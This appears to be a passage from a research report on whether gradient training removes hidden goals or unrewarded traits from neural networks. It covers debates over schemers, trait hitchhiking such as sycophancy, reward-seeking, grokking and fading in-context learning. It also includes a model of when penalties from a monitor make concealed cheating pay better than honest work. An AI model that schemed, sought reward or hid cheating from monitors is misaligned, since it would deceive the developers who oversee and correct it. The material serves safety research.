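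Carlsmith's estimates suggest that the burden of the extra reasoning outweighs the saving from a simple goal. He considers a model with a trillion parameters and assumes that at most 1% of them represent 10,000 or more concepts as complex as honesty. That allows at most a million parameters per concept, so a goal that avoided the concept would save at most 0.0001% of the model. But a schemer would need to understand honesty anyway to pass its tests, so it would save only on specifying which concept is its goal. Choosing among 2⁵⁰ concepts takes at most 50 bits, which at one parameter per bit is one twenty-billionth of the model.

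To estimate how much computation the reasoning uses, Carlsmith imagines a network of 1,000 layers that performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence. If deciding to behave well takes ten steps, it uses about 0.1% of the available computation. That percentage is a thousand times larger than even the generous estimate of the saving, but the saving is a share of parameters, and he gives no way to convert between the two. The calculation also assumes that the model decides again for every input and does nothing useful at the same time. A model that reasons in parallel, or remembers its decision, would need much less extra computation.

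He thinks both effects are so small that other factors, such as when the developers happen to stop training, would outweigh them. He calls this tolerance for small inefficiencies "slack". Intensive monitoring would make scheming take more effort, because a schemer would find it harder to tell a real opportunity from a trap. Developers could also put models under more time pressure, though this might make them less capable.

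Two of Carlsmith's side remarks bear more directly on whether a hidden goal would last. The first is that a model might store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of working it out each time. Carlsmith suggests that training could then fix the conclusion in place and remove the goal that led to it, in which case gradient descent would be making Christiano's cut. The second is an objection he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. If every long-term goal leads to the same good behaviour, the score does not depend on which one the model has, so the goal could "float around" from one to another. This is a real possibility by the reasoning about drift in unused weights, but it would not necessarily turn a schemer into an honest model.

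### The dispute over counting

Some arguments for expecting schemers count the goals that would produce them. Many possible goals would make a model scheme, while few would make it directly want what training rewards, so among models with high scores there are "more" schemers. Carlsmith does not accept the conclusion that training will therefore probably produce a schemer, because it assumes that every high-scoring model is equally likely. In his example, there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal, but 100 steps of gradient descent could overcome those odds if each step can halve the range of possibilities. He does give weight to a "hazy" version of the argument, in which the many routes to scheming make it a serious possibility until someone shows why training would avoid it.

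*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) argues against both versions with a parallel argument about memorisation. Suppose a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all the examples has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly every other problem. Networks do learn to add, which they would never do if training were equally likely to pick any of these functions.

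Networks can also fit their training data without learning the general rule. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained classifiers to fail on new examples. These classifiers had nearly perfect training accuracy but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, although some of the bad solutions lay close to its path. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting possible solutions is little help in predicting which one training will find, and they put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at 0.1% or less. They also deny that a model's goals are separate components that training selects independently of its behaviour.

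Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. A network's weights, like the text of a program, can implement the same function in many ways. Suppose a program has N bits of memory and a rule takes up n of them. The remaining bits can have any values, so 2^(N−n) settings implement the rule. A rule that is 20 bits shorter has about a million times as many settings. Addition has a short description and a table of arbitrary answers has a long one, so counting this way correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. In a later exchange under the essay, Steven Byrnes likewise argued that counting and simplicity amount to the same argument. He granted that the extra computation needed for deception makes schemers less likely, though perhaps only very slightly.

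Belrose and Pope answered that reasoning about idealised computer programs may not apply to neural networks. They cited evidence that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. Carlsmith replied that such evidence was worth arguing for directly, since counting arguments assume no knowledge of what training favours.

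*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if you choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if you choose its midpoint at random within the circle. The question has no answer until someone specifies how to choose the chord. Similarly, the share of schemers among high-scoring networks depends on what one counts and how likely training is to produce each network.

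The addition example refutes the version of the argument that treats all functions as equally likely, but not the version that weights them by simplicity. However, nobody has measured those weights for hidden goals in real networks. Even a correct count would show only which networks training is likely to reach, not whether training removes a hidden goal that a network already has.

### What gradient training does instead

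Gradient descent does not minimise circuit size. The developer fixes the number of layers and neurons in advance, and a standard network runs every layer on every input, so removing unnecessary reasoning inside those layers does not make the network faster. Reasoning written out as text is an exception, because each additional word takes time and the developer can penalise length.

Weight decay penalises large weights rather than the number of gates. Suppose 100 neurons carry the same signal and the next layer needs it at full strength. Reading it from one neuron requires a weight of 1, whose square is 1. Reading a hundredth of it from each neuron requires 100 weights of 0.01, whose squares add up to 0.01. A penalty on squared weights therefore favours using all 100 neurons, whereas the smallest circuit would use only one.

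A toy model shows when training would make Christiano's cut. Suppose the useful part of a network needs an input of 1 to run, and receives

wd + b

where d is the daemon's decision, w is the weight on it and b is a constant that the network adds on every input. In training, d is always 1. The cut means moving from w = 1 and b = 0 to w = 0 and b = 1. The loss depends only on the sum w + b, which is 1 in both cases, so the loss alone never causes the move.

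If weight decay applies to w but not to b, as in many training set-ups, decay shrinks w and the loss gradient restores the sum by raising w and b equally. Under plain gradient descent, w then falls towards zero with a half-life of about 1.39/(ηλ) steps, twice that of an unused weight. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1, this is about 139,000 steps. Once w reaches zero, the weights that compute the decision no longer affect the output, and decay can shrink them too. If decay applies equally to w and b, each settles at about one half, and the network still depends partly on the daemon. The same happens in a network without constants like b if it instead uses an always-active feature of equal strength.

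By Christiano's argument, a decision that always comes out the same way in training is redundant. Whether training removes it depends on weight decay and on how easily the decision can be separated from the useful computation. If both use the same neurons, the loss gradient maintains those neurons.

Hubinger's argument is about the smallest circuits, so it doesn't directly show how often trained networks are deceptive. If his assumptions hold, though, stronger pressure toward small networks would not by itself rule out harmful policies, since even the smallest circuit can find and run one.

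Under Carlsmith's "contributors to reward" frame, gradient descent can remove extra reasoning if that reasoning uses capacity that would otherwise improve the score and small changes to the weights can redirect that capacity. This argument does not require training to find the smallest circuit. The pressure to remove the reasoning is weaker in a large network with spare capacity. His "extra criteria" frame depends on what training favours. Most of the experimental evidence for simplicity bias concerns the features networks learn first, so it leaves open what happens to a hidden aim once a network has one.

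## How reinforcement learning selects traits nobody rewarded

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely, along with any other traits those outputs share. If a model's correct answers to arithmetic problems also tend to be its politest ones, rewarding correctness can make it more polite, even though nobody scored politeness. Selective breeding can have the same effect. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev selected silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call the equivalent in language models "trait hitchhiking". They describe it with the Price equation, which biologists use to track natural selection. A hitchhiking trait can become rarer as well as more common.

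### The Price equation

Let x be a prompt and a the model's output. A trait is any property that can be scored from such a pair or from the model's activations on it, and s is the score. For politeness, s might be 1 for a polite answer and 0 for any other. If Pr_t(x, a) is the probability of the pair at training step t, the average level of the trait is

T_t = Σ Pr_t(x, a) s_t(x, a) = E[s_t]

A training step changes the probabilities. Define the ratio of new to old as

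ω_t(x, a) = Pr_{t+1}(x, a) / Pr_t(x, a)

An output that becomes 10% more likely has ω = 1.1. The average of ω, weighted by the old probabilities, is always 1 because the probabilities add up to 1 before and after the step.

The new trait level averages the new scores over the new probabilities, which is the same as averaging ω_t s_{t+1} over the old ones. Write s_{t+1} as s_t + Δs_t, where Δs_t is the change in the score of a fixed pair, and subtract the old level:

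ΔT_t = E[ω_t s_t] − E[s_t] + E[ω_t Δs_t]

Since E[ω_t] = 1, the first two terms are the covariance of ω_t and s_t, so

ΔT_t = Cov(ω_t, s_t) + E[ω_t Δs_t]

The covariance, called the selection term, is positive when the outputs that gained probability show more of the trait than the others. The remaining part, the transmission term, reflects changes in the score of the same output. A polite answer is equally polite whichever version of the model wrote it, so transmission is zero for any trait that can be scored from the text alone. It can be nonzero for an internal trait, such as how strongly a feature responds to a given text, because training can change that response.

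Suppose 20% of outputs show a trait, and one step multiplies their probability by 1.1. The trait rises to 22%. The other outputs fall from 80% to 78%, so their average ω is 0.975. For a yes-or-no trait at level p, the selection term is

p(1 − p)(ω₁ − ω₀)

where ω₁ and ω₀ are the average ratios for outputs with and without the trait. Here that gives 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.02, as it should. If outputs with the trait gain no more than the others, ω₁ equals ω₀ and selection leaves the trait at 20%.

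The factor p(1 − p) is zero when none of the model's outputs show the trait and also when all of them do, so selection cannot act on the trait in either case.

A language model gives almost every possible output some small probability, so few traits are completely absent. But reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs that the model produces. If a trait appears in one output in a million, a run that samples 12,800 outputs has only about a 1% chance of producing it once or more. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that what a model tries during training similarly determines which motives are rewarded or penalized.

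The selection term in the Price equation includes every change in an output's probability, whatever caused it. In the simplest case, each update would multiply an output's probability by 1 + η(R − R̄), where η is the step size, R is the output's reward and R̄ is the average reward. The selection term would then be η Cov(R, s), so a trait s would rise exactly when it correlated positively with reward. Real updates change weights that outputs share, so an output can also gain probability through interference or noise.

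For unmeasured structure, the transmission term matters just as much. If weight decay wore away an idle feature without changing any output, ω would be 1 everywhere, so the selection term would be zero and the transmission term would account for the feature's entire decline. A trait scored only from text would show no change.

### Following traits through training

Soubki and colleagues began with a model small enough to calculate exactly, a table of probabilities for 16 possible answers to each of 512 prompts. Each answer had a hidden quality that determined its chance of earning a reward. They marked some answers with a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. They trained the table for 2,000 updates with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The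 trait became more common when its correlation with quality was positive and less common when it was negative.

Their next experiment used a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and four-option arithmetic questions. Except in a control condition, each prompt included a suggestion from the user, such as "My guess is B". The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. To measure sycophancy, they showed the model 512 questions with two different wrong suggestions and checked whether its answers changed with the suggestion. The score ranges from 0, if the suggestion had no effect, to 1, if the model always copied it.

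When suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, the score ended near zero. At higher accuracies, some models ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. This happened in one of three runs at 50% accuracy, and in two of three at both 75% and 90%. Models trained without suggestions answered 99% of questions correctly when tested without a hint, so the model could learn the arithmetic.

This trait is a passenger in a slightly different sense from the one in the table. Nobody asked for sycophancy, but the training data made it an effective way to earn reward, since guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time and copying the suggestion succeeds 90% of the time. Runs with the same hint accuracy also turned out differently, so the reward and the data did not determine the outcome on their own.

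Soubki and colleagues then studied features inside a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, while training it on school-level word problems. They found the features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each activation vector with a few active features out of many possible ones. They chose 15 of the 32,768 features in a middle layer: five most active on correct answers, five most active on wrong ones, and five almost uncorrelated with correctness. They trained only the layers above the one they measured, so a given text always produced the same feature scores and transmission was zero.

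Over 20 updates, the features associated with correct answers generally rose and those associated with wrong answers generally fell. Most of the change came in the first three to five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving afterward. The uncorrelated features stayed close to where they started.

Repeating the experiment with every layer trained also changed the features themselves. The average size of the transmission term was 55% of the average size of the total change for the five features associated with correct answers, and 2% for the five associated with wrong answers. Over the first three updates of one run, selection raised one feature's average activation by about 0.10, because the model wrote more of the texts that activate it, but transmission lowered it by about 0.15, because the same texts now activated it less. The total change was a small decline, which on its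 own would hide the selection in the feature's favour.

That decline could appear even if the model kept the concept, because the autoencoder stayed fixed while the model changed. The concept may have shifted to a slightly different direction in the model's activations, which a fixed autoencoder or probe can miss.

In all these experiments, the Price equation closely matched the measured changes. In the sycophancy runs, the final estimate differed from the measurement by less than 0.016 on average in every condition, and for the features in the frozen layer, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.98. But the equation is an identity that follows from the definitions of an average and a ratio, so it would hold even if the weights had moved at random. A close match shows that the researchers sampled enough outputs to estimate the terms accurately, but it is not evidence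 for any theory of what caused the change. Soubki and colleagues themselves describe the calculation as accounting, and it cannot forecast an update's effect because it needs the probabilities from after the update.

This finding is the more informative one because the identity did not guarantee that correlations measured before training would predict which way a feature would move. However, it covers only ten features and 20 updates, and the correlation between a trait and reward can change as a model learns.

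### From accounting to causes

A developer who wants to prevent an unwanted trait needs to know what made ω larger for the outputs that show it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The Price equation shows that outputs with a trait became more probable, and the decomposition is meant to identify which pressures caused the increase, so that developers can act on them. The researchers report verifying the framework on several models and reinforcement learning set-ups. One of its predictions is that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

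Much of the argument about such strategies has been qualitative, and *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* brings several of the arguments together. It treats an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence what the AI does in certain contexts. A pattern gains influence if it produces behaviour that causes training to strengthen it. In this account, a motive is a pattern that favours actions the AI expects to bring about some result. The term is used to predict behaviour and does not imply a distinct component inside the network.

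Suppose an AI is trained to write code, and its reward combines the number of tests its code passes with a score from a grading model. An AI that gets the highest possible reward could be aiming at reward itself, could be a schemer in Carlsmith's sense, or could have a collection of narrow habits, such as passing tests where there are tests and pleasing the grader where there is one. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that even an AI with a simple aim need not be aiming at reward, because aiming at something closely tied to reward can work equally well.

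The Price equation shows why reward cannot select between such motives. Suppose a model writes out its reasoning, and 70% of its outputs show an interest in the task while 30% show an interest in the reward. If both kinds earn the same reward and updates depend only on reward, ω averages 1 for each, and the split stays at 70 to 30 however long training continues. If the model does not write out its reasoning, the outputs may be identical, and any change in the motive behind them would be part of the transmission term.

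The outcome then depends on the starting odds and on everything else that shapes the network. *The behavioral selection model* compares this to Bayesian inference, in which evidence multiplies prior odds and leaves them unchanged when it fits every hypothesis equally well. It lists influences on the odds, including what the model learned in pretraining and the simplicity, speed and counting arguments from the debate over schemers. It also discusses Carlsmith's suggestion that a schemer could lose its original goal through disuse, although reward alone would not cause this.

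Reinforcement learning can select between motives when they lead to different outputs. If some coding tests are faulty, an AI that does whatever passes them scores higher than one that writes the code its developers intended, so training selects against the intended motive. But training can only reinforce behavior the model tries. Many current models probably finish training without learning certain forms of cheating that would have raised their scores, because they never came across them.

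Developers also select between motives when they test a model and decide whether to release or retrain it. For example, they might credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeking model would accept and be retrained, but a model seeking influence after release would refuse and pass the test. This selection can therefore remove one unwanted motive and leave another.

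### Reward-seeking across many environments

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to work out when training would favour reasoning about reward. In the model, every output either involves such reasoning or relies on a local skill, a way of doing that particular task without thinking about how it will be graded. Each approach has its own success rate, which improves with practice and can eventually become perfect.

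In a single environment, reward-seeking can win out over the local skill if it succeeds more often at first and the local skill does not catch up too quickly, or if both start out equally successful and reward-seeking improves faster. If the local skill catches up, selection between them stops, so it matters how common reward-seeking is at the start. Suppose reward-seeking succeeds ten percentage points more often, and each training step adds that gap of 0.1 to the logarithm of its odds. If it begins in 1% of outputs, it reaches half of them after about 46 steps. If it begins in 0.01%, it needs about 92 steps, which gives the local skill twice as long to catch up.

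When training covers many environments, the result also depends on how well each trait transfers between them. A habit of working out what the grader rewards could help in every environment, while a trick for sorting lists helps in few. If reward-seeking starts with an advantage on average and transfers to new environments at least as well as the local skills do, adding environments makes it more likely to dominate. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more environments it needs to take over. In the simulations, the boundary for takeover was close to a straight line when starting frequency and number of environments were both plotted on logarithmic scales. This agrees with the prediction about varied training in Trait Selection Decomposition.

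*Physics of RL* calls its own assumptions strong and unrealistic. In its model, for example, getting better at a task does not help the reward-seeking approach, although a reward-seeking AI still has to write code to score well on a coding problem. One reader pointed out that the model assigns no penalty to either skill. Another observed that reward-seeking is not the only skill that transfers across environments, since arithmetic also transfers widely. The argument therefore applies to general abilities of every kind, and it supports reward-seeking only to the extent that reward-seeking outperforms the others.

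The proposed test is to train small language models where reward-seeking gives a known advantage and see whether training follows the predicted curves. Evidence from existing models is mixed so far. Apollo Research and OpenAI measured a growing tendency to side with the grader during a training run of OpenAI's o3, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find the effect in the open model Olmo 3.

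### Penalties for detected misconduct

If developers catch a model cheating, they can add a penalty to the reward. This also selects among behaviours, based on what a monitor detects. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, models when such a penalty removes cheating and when it favours cheating that the monitor misses. Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist, notes that mutations in natural selection arise blindly, whereas gradient training changes behaviour in the direction of higher reward, so a penalty might help create concealed cheating as well as spread it.

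In his model, an AI can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way, or report that a task is impossible. Some tasks really are impossible, but the AI can only estimate which ones. Under the penalty, the AI gets no reward for cheating that the monitor detects. Concealed cheating is then better for the AI than open cheating whenever the benefit of a lower chance of detection outweighs the effort of concealment. Whether it is also better than honest work depends on the task.

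For example, suppose a solved task earns 1, and effort subtracts 0.3 for honest work, 0.05 for cheating and another 0.05 for concealing it. The monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating. After the penalty, open cheating earns an average of 0.05 and concealed cheating 0.6. Honest work earns 0.7 on a task that is certainly solvable, so it is the best option there. But if the AI puts the chance that a task is impossible above about 14%, concealed cheating earns more on average than honest work. The monitor would have to catch more than 90% of concealed cheating to make it unprofitable even on impossible tasks.

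If concealed cheating is rare when the penalty begins, it takes time to spread, and the penalty can appear to work for a while. Even later, the number of detected cases can fall either because the cheating has stopped or because it has become harder to see. Hochberg suggests comparing the training monitor with an independent one that is not used in training or in choosing between versions. If the independent monitor is better at catching concealed cheating, a persistent gap between the two is a sign of it. Agreement between them is weaker evidence that there is none, because cheating that evades one monitor may evade both.

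If developers remove the reward for all cheating, for instance by repairing a faulty test, training doesn't favour concealment, because concealed cheating no longer earns anything. Developers can also reward an AI for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. In the example, such a report would have to earn more than 0.6, and developers would need to check some reports to discourage false ones. When Hochberg simulated a single network with weights shared across tasks, adding this reward together with the penalty often failed. With the Adam optimizer, honest reports had not displaced concealed cheating by the end of any run, probably because training on solvable tasks also reduced reporting on impossible ones. Rewarding reports from the start of training nearly always solved the problem.

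Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs in which other researchers had taught language models to write code. Training rewarded the models for passing a visible test and penalised them based on a probe for deception, while further tests stayed hidden. In 119 runs, the final model had a low probe score. Yet in 75 of these, the model passed the visible test at least ten percentage points more often than it passed all the tests.

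He then looked at the same probe's scores when the original, untrained model read the same outputs. This flagged 52 of the 119 runs, and 42 of those had one of the large gaps. In the 52 flagged runs, the text still got a high probe score in the original network, and the low score came from a change in how the trained network represented the text, which is transmission in the Price equation. The other 67 runs scored low in both networks, but 33 of them still had large gaps, which only the hidden tests revealed.

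These runs do not show that the penalties increased concealment. Gaps of more than 30 points became rarer as the penalty grew, occurring in 21 of 29 comparable runs with no penalty and in 46 of 86, 31 of 90 and 13 of 90 runs at successively higher penalties. A large gap also does not prove deliberate cheating, since code can fail hidden tests for ordinary reasons. Representations changed during training even without a penalty, so a low probe score alone does not show that a model learned to evade the probe.

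## Experiments with longer training on an unchanged task

The most direct test of whether training removes structure is to keep training a network on the same task and examine its internals along the way. Researchers first did this with small networks, where they knew which structure might disappear, and more recently with language models.

### Features the task does not need

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images that varied in shape, texture and colour, and trained each image classifier to name only one of these features. They then froze each network and fitted linear probes for all three. They used untrained networks as a baseline, because a probe can recover information even from a network with random weights. A second set of images showed large letters, each made up of small copies of a different letter.

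In an untrained AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, probes on the last convolutional layer identified both the large and the small letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. After 90 passes through the training images, the probes did better on the letter the network had learned to name and worse on the other, though still better than chance. Results were similar for the three-feature images and for a deeper network, ResNet-50. Hermann and Lampinen call the decline "suppression", but this report calls it partial decay because the representation itself became harder to read.

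They also trained networks on images in which two features predicted the label equally well, for example because every shape had its own colour. The networks came to represent colour almost perfectly, while shape became harder to decode in some layers than it was before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, the same happened to texture. In each pair, the networks favoured the feature that was easier to decode before training.

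Weight decay probably had little to do with these losses. On the three-feature images, training took about 4,900 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.0001. If the decay was applied separately from the gradient, it would have shrunk an unused weight by only about 0.015%, although L2 regularization with Adam could have shrunk it more. The gradient itself is a likelier cause, since it shrank the weights on irrelevant pixels in Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio's analysis.

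Besides the usual limits of probes, the experiment is limited because the features that weakened were by-products of random weights. Such by-products may be easier to lose than learned abilities. In Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson's experiments, for example, a pretrained network's ability to recognise birds survived further training.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network builds a structure and later loses it. The network first memorises its training examples, then learns the rule behind them after many more passes through them. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happens inside a network during this change.

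The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers start again from zero after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30% of them, using that whole set in every step. It soon answered every training example correctly but did badly on the other pairs. At around 10,000 steps, its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100%.

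The rule it learned treats addition as rotation. The network represents each number as an angle and combines the two angles. Its output for a possible answer c is roughly a sum of terms

cos(w_k(a + b − c)), with w_k = 2πk/113

for five values of k, which Nanda and colleagues call key frequencies. If c is the right answer, every term equals 1. If c is wrong, some of the terms are well below 1, so the right answer gets the largest output.

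Knowing the frequencies, they could measure the two solutions separately. They removed the five frequencies from the output to see how well the network did by memorisation alone, and removed everything else to see how well it did by the rule. From the start to step 1,400, the network memorised the training examples and did not use the rule. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually began to rely on the rule, although its loss on both training and new examples stayed flat. From step 9,400 to step 14,000, weight decay removed what was left of the memorising circuit. The loss on new examples suddenly fell only then, because the remains of that circuit had been adding wrong answers to the output.

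The timing is consistent with the rate at which weight decay shrinks unused weights. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1, an unused weight halves in about 700 steps, compared with 69,000 in the earlier example. Over the 4,600 steps of the last phase, it would shrink to about 1% of its size. Weaker decay delayed grokking considerably, and without decay or another form of regularization the networks never grokked.

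When Nanda and colleagues removed the directions for the five frequencies from the fully trained network, its loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 it would get by giving every answer the same probability. The memorising circuit could therefore no longer produce right answers by itself. This test measures only what reaches the output, so it can't show whether the circuit was erased or just suppressed. But the sum of the squared weights also dropped sharply in the last phase of training, which suggests that the circuit was erased.

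### Why decay keeps one circuit and removes another

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that weight decay favours the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that produces the same output with smaller weights. The usual loss keeps falling as the output for the right answer grows, so its gradient strengthens every circuit that gives right answers. Weight decay opposes this by shrinking the weights, and the net effect favours the more efficient circuit. The memorising circuit appears first only because it is quicker to learn.

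A simplified calculation shows how strong this preference is. Suppose the two circuits together must produce a fixed output for the right answer, and producing a share w costs

P²w^(2/κ)

in squared weights. P is the size of the circuit's weights when w is 1, and κ is roughly the number of layers, because multiplying the weights in κ layers by c multiplies the output by c^κ. If κ is below 2, the cheapest combination has

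w_rule / w_mem = (P_mem / P_rule)^(2κ/(2 − κ))

In a simulation, Varma and colleagues used κ = 1.2 and a memorising circuit with weights twice as large as the rule's. With these values, the rule supplies eight times as much of the output as the memorising circuit. If κ is 2 or more, the solution with the lowest weight penalty uses the rule alone. If κ = 1 and the two circuits have equal weight penalties, each supplies half of the output, as the decision d and the constant b did in the toy model of a daemon. Weight decay therefore removes a redundant circuit more completely when the circuit runs through several layers.

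Efficiency also depends on the number of training examples. Memorising more examples requires larger weights, while the rule requires weights of the same size regardless. Varma and colleagues confirmed this by measuring networks that could only memorise, because their training answers were random, and networks that relied almost entirely on the rule. Below some critical number of examples, memorising should require smaller weights than the rule, and weight decay should then remove the rule.

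To test this, they took networks that had learned the rule perfectly and continued training them on a small part of the same data. If the part was small enough, accuracy on all other sums fell to nearly zero. As the theory predicts, the final accuracy did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. The networks had seen no new examples and no evidence against the rule. They lost it only because memorizing the remaining answers required smaller weights than computing the rule.

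Earlier training also mattered. One network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 examples to reach roughly 70% accuracy on new sums, but networks that had already learned the rule kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues concluded that a single critical number of examples is too simple an account, because the starting weights affect which circuits training produces. They acknowledged that other researchers had seen grokking without weight decay, and suggested that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker effect.

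### When decay is too strong

Weight decay can also remove circuits that the training score depends on. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on addition modulo 97 after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. The addition rule could not reproduce the false answers, so a network had to memorise them to get a perfect training score.

Without regularization, the networks reproduced nearly all the false answers and also got nearly all new sums right, using largely separate groups of neurons for the two tasks. When Doshi and colleagues deleted the memorising neurons one by one, accuracy fell on the false answers and stayed high on everything else. With a weight decay of 15, almost no memorising neurons remained at the end of training. Accuracy on the training set was about 65%, because the network now gave the correct sum where the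 training answer was false.

With a decay of 20, the networks reached the same state and then lost the rule as well. Their weights shrank towards zero, and accuracy fell to chance on both old and new sums. At their learning rate of 0.01, this decay removes 20% of every weight at each step, so an unused weight halves in about three steps. The collapse also occurred only with adaptive optimizers, such as Adam, and certain activation functions, such as one that squares its input. With a squaring activation, the gradient on an incoming weight is proportional to a product of weights, so it shrinks as they do.

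Networks trained with batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's activations, also stopped reproducing the false answers, but most of their memorising neurons were still there. Training had only reduced those neurons' contribution to the output. Judged by accuracy alone, these networks looked like the ones trained with strong decay, which had removed the memorising neurons.

### In-context learning that fades

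In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, without a change to its weights. For instance, a model that reads a few words paired with made-up code names can give the right code name when one of the words appears again. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that this ability can appear early in training and later fade.

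Their transformer saw eight pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and had to label a ninth picture. Three of the eight always showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could find the matching pictures and copy their label (in-context learning). Each of the 1,600 characters kept the same label throughout training, so the network could also memorise the labels instead. To see which strategy it used, they tested it on sequences with randomly reassigned labels, which only in-context learning can solve.

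An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 training steps, before in-context learning peaked. Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps, and in-context learning rose and then disappeared. The training loss kept falling throughout. Accuracy on the training sequences was 100%, so a developer who measured only that accuracy would not have noticed the disappearance.

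Adding layers did not prevent the decline. Wider networks and networks with more characters to learn lost the ability more slowly. Making some characters much more common than others delayed the loss, but when the distribution was very uneven, the ability never appeared. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the pictures with word representations from Meta's Llama models.

In-context learning faded without weight decay, unlike the memorising circuit in grokking. Moderate L2 regularization preserved it for as long as the experiments ran, and memorisation faded instead. With stronger regularization, in-context learning faded again. In-context learning apparently needs smaller weights than memorising 1,600 labels does, which would fit the efficiency account, as Varma and colleagues also suggested. Regularizing only the layers that other research links to stored facts, or only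 those that process the pictures, also reduced the loss of in-context learning. Regularizing only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the input, did not.

Both strategies gave right answers, so small differences in the loss must explain the switch. Singh and colleagues suggested that when attention matches pictures, it always gives some weight to the wrong ones. A stored label avoids that error, so relying on it makes the network slightly more confident in the right answer.

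### What replaces in-context learning

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined a simpler network with two attention layers, on a task with 12,800 characters and two labelled pictures before each question. The final network used its stored knowledge of a character's label to find that label in the input and then copied it, so pure memorisation had not taken over. When the right label appeared next to the wrong picture, the network still chose it over the other label 98.7% of the time. It did little better than chance when the right label was missing from the input.

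The second layer did nearly the same job under both strategies. To test this, the researchers put the second layer from the end of training into copies of the network from earlier stages. Except for those from the very beginning of training, the copies behaved just as the originals had, including in when they used in-context learning. The change of strategy came from the first layer, whose attention heads gradually stopped passing information about each picture to the label that followed it.

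These surviving parts made in-context learning easier to learn. A new network struggled to learn from data that required in-context learning, but one given the original network's second layer, taken from the end of its training, learned quickly. Second layers from the middle of another run, which trained only on the replacement strategy, also helped, although in-context learning had never been useful in that run. The benefit is therefore not necessarily a trace of the lost ability. Second layers from the end of that other run did not help, so the original network's history may have left some trace, but the two runs also differed in their training data.

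Singh and colleagues summarised the competition in a toy loss function,

(L₁ + μ)L₂ + α‖a‖²‖d‖²

where L₁ is the error of in-context learning and L₂ that of the replacement. The vector a stands for the part that only in-context learning uses, and d for the part that only the replacement uses. Both errors also depend on two shared parts. The number μ is a small handicap for in-context learning, and α penalises having both a and d. In their simulation d is larger and slower to learn. In-context learning therefore appears first, but when μ is positive only the replacement can bring the loss to zero, and the penalty then drives a to zero. If μ is zero, in-context learning gets there first and stays.

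The penalty α is an assumption, but the model led to a correct prediction. If imperfect matching puts in-context learning at a disadvantage, removing that disadvantage should preserve the ability. The researchers changed the training data so that the input always contained an exact copy of the picture in question, instead of another drawing of the same character. In-context learning then persisted in the small network and showed no sign of decline in the twelve-layer one.

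Large language models still learn in context after training on trillions of words. In the 2023 experiments, this ability faded more slowly when the data had a large number of classes. Natural language has many rare words, which may be one reason the ability lasts in large language models. But none of these experiments used a full language model, so they show only that the ability can fade while the loss improves.

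### Following features through pretraining

In a language model, researchers don't know beforehand which structures might disappear, so they have to find features at each checkpoint and then decide which ones are the same across checkpoints. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues did this in *Features have life history. And we should care* (May 2026) for two Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million weights. Pythia is a family of open language models with published checkpoints from throughout pretraining.

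They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on four layers at each of seven checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000. To match features between neighbouring checkpoints, they recorded when each feature was active on the same 20,000 pieces of text and paired features whose activity had a correlation of at least 0.5. They counted a feature as surviving if it had an unbroken chain of matches to the last checkpoint.

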